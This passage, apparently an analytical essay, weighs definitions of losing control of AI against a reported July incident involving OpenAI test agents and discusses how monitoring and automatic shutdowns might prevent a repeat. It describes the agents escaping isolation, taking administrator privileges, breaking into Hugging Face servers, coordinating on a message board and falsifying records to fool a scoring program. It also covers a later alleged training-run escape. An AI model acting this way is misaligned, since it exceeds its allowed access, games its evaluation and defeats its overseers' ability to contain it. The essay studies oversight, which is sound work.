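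On this view, a person in control must be able to set and change goals. She also needs a working feedback loop and enough possible responses to deal with whatever gets in the way, as Ashby's law requires. The goals of the parts must also fit the goals of the whole. In the July incident, this fit between goals failed first, because the agents were trying to pass while OpenAI was trying to measure. The feedback loop also failed, because the people who could intervene did not know what the agents were doing.

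Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to a person or group and to a level of goals. OpenAI lost control of its agents' isolation but could still shut the tests down and run its business. Hugging Face, which had never been in charge of the agents, lost control of some of its servers and regained it by cutting off the agents' access. The definition therefore covers people harmed by an outside AI system. Under it, people can also lose control to quite simple AI, even if the AI gains no control itself.

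This notion of control requires much more than causal influence and much less than complete prediction, since "reliably" implies something like bounded prediction. But the definition doesn't mention moral reasons or require anyone to be accountable, so a secret police force that reliably finds dissidents would be in control. People who lower their hopes could also still count as being in control. If AI left someone with few attainable goals and she learned to want only those, she could still set and achieve goals. Chin and colleagues count giving up too soon as one way to lose control, but they would need to say when a change of goals is a loss and when it is sensible.

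Other definitions focus on the AI. Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, grade loss of control by its severity and persistence. A driverless car that kills someone in a single crash causes severe harm, but the loss of control may be over in a second. The July incident lasted for days, and its reported harm was limited to data, credentials and the work of repairing systems. Grading incidents this way only makes sense if there were limits the system should have stayed within and people had some ability to bring it back. It helps people decide how urgent an incident is, but doesn't identify who should have been in control.

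In 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguished active from passive loss of control. Active loss means that an AI system behaves in ways that undermine people's control, for example by hiding what it does or resisting a shutdown. Passive loss means that people stop exercising real oversight because the system is too fast or opaque, or because they trust it too much. Active loss concerns people's ability to observe and stop a system, while passive loss concerns something closer to meaningful human control, since people may still have an off switch but never have good grounds for using it.

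In the July incident, the agents evaded barriers and experimented with falsifying records, though METR found that they were trying to deceive the scoring program rather than people. Staff also let a test continue after an alarm, and the company had not applied its best monitoring to the tests.

By any of the definitions above, OpenAI had some control over its agents in April that it lacked on 12 July, and it regained much of that control by the end of the month. Some critics argue that people never controlled AI and so cannot lose control of it, which would be true if control meant being able to predict everything an AI does.

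### Can limits and monitoring be enough?

OpenAI's response to the incident assumes that people can control agents without approving each action. The company now isolates risky work more strictly and uses AI programs to check its agents' reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

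That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitoring with this incident in mind before it made the comparison, so the monitor may not detect a different kind of escape. The hundredfold improvement may also not be enough when there are many agents. If one agent in 100 would attack another system, a hundredfold reduction makes it one in 10,000, and among 30,000 agents there would still probably be at least one. In July, a single agent started the main message board that about 1,200 agents eventually used.

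A later episode suggests that a company can detect a problem quickly and still be slow to stop it. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The company detected this within minutes, but according to the complaint, nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. OpenAI could test its response with drills, as fire brigades do, by staging a harmless escape and timing how long it takes someone to stop the run.

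OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually shut agents down without waiting for a person. This need not reduce human control if people choose the conditions for a shutdown and test that it works, because the system then carries out a decision they have already made, faster than they could. The agents must also be unable to interfere with the shutdown, and in July they had gained administrator privileges over parts of the network that was supposed to contain them.

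A pessimist can point out that these agents found flaws that experts had missed, and that experts could not fully reconstruct what the agents had done. More capable agents will presumably find more such flaws, and their actions will be harder to reconstruct. If no responsible group can say what such agents might do with their tools, nobody can set a limit on the outcomes and show that it will hold.

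The incident doesn't show that this point has come. OpenAI ignored or misjudged several warnings, ran the tests without safeguards it already had, and left its monitors switched off, so the July incident is better evidence of what happens without those precautions than with them. But whoever wants to run the agents needs evidence that their limits hold for the whole group, including when the agents cooperate, and the pessimist doesn't have to prove that control is impossible. If OpenAI can't produce that evidence for 30,000 agents with access to shared services, it can run fewer of them, take away some of their tools, or wait.
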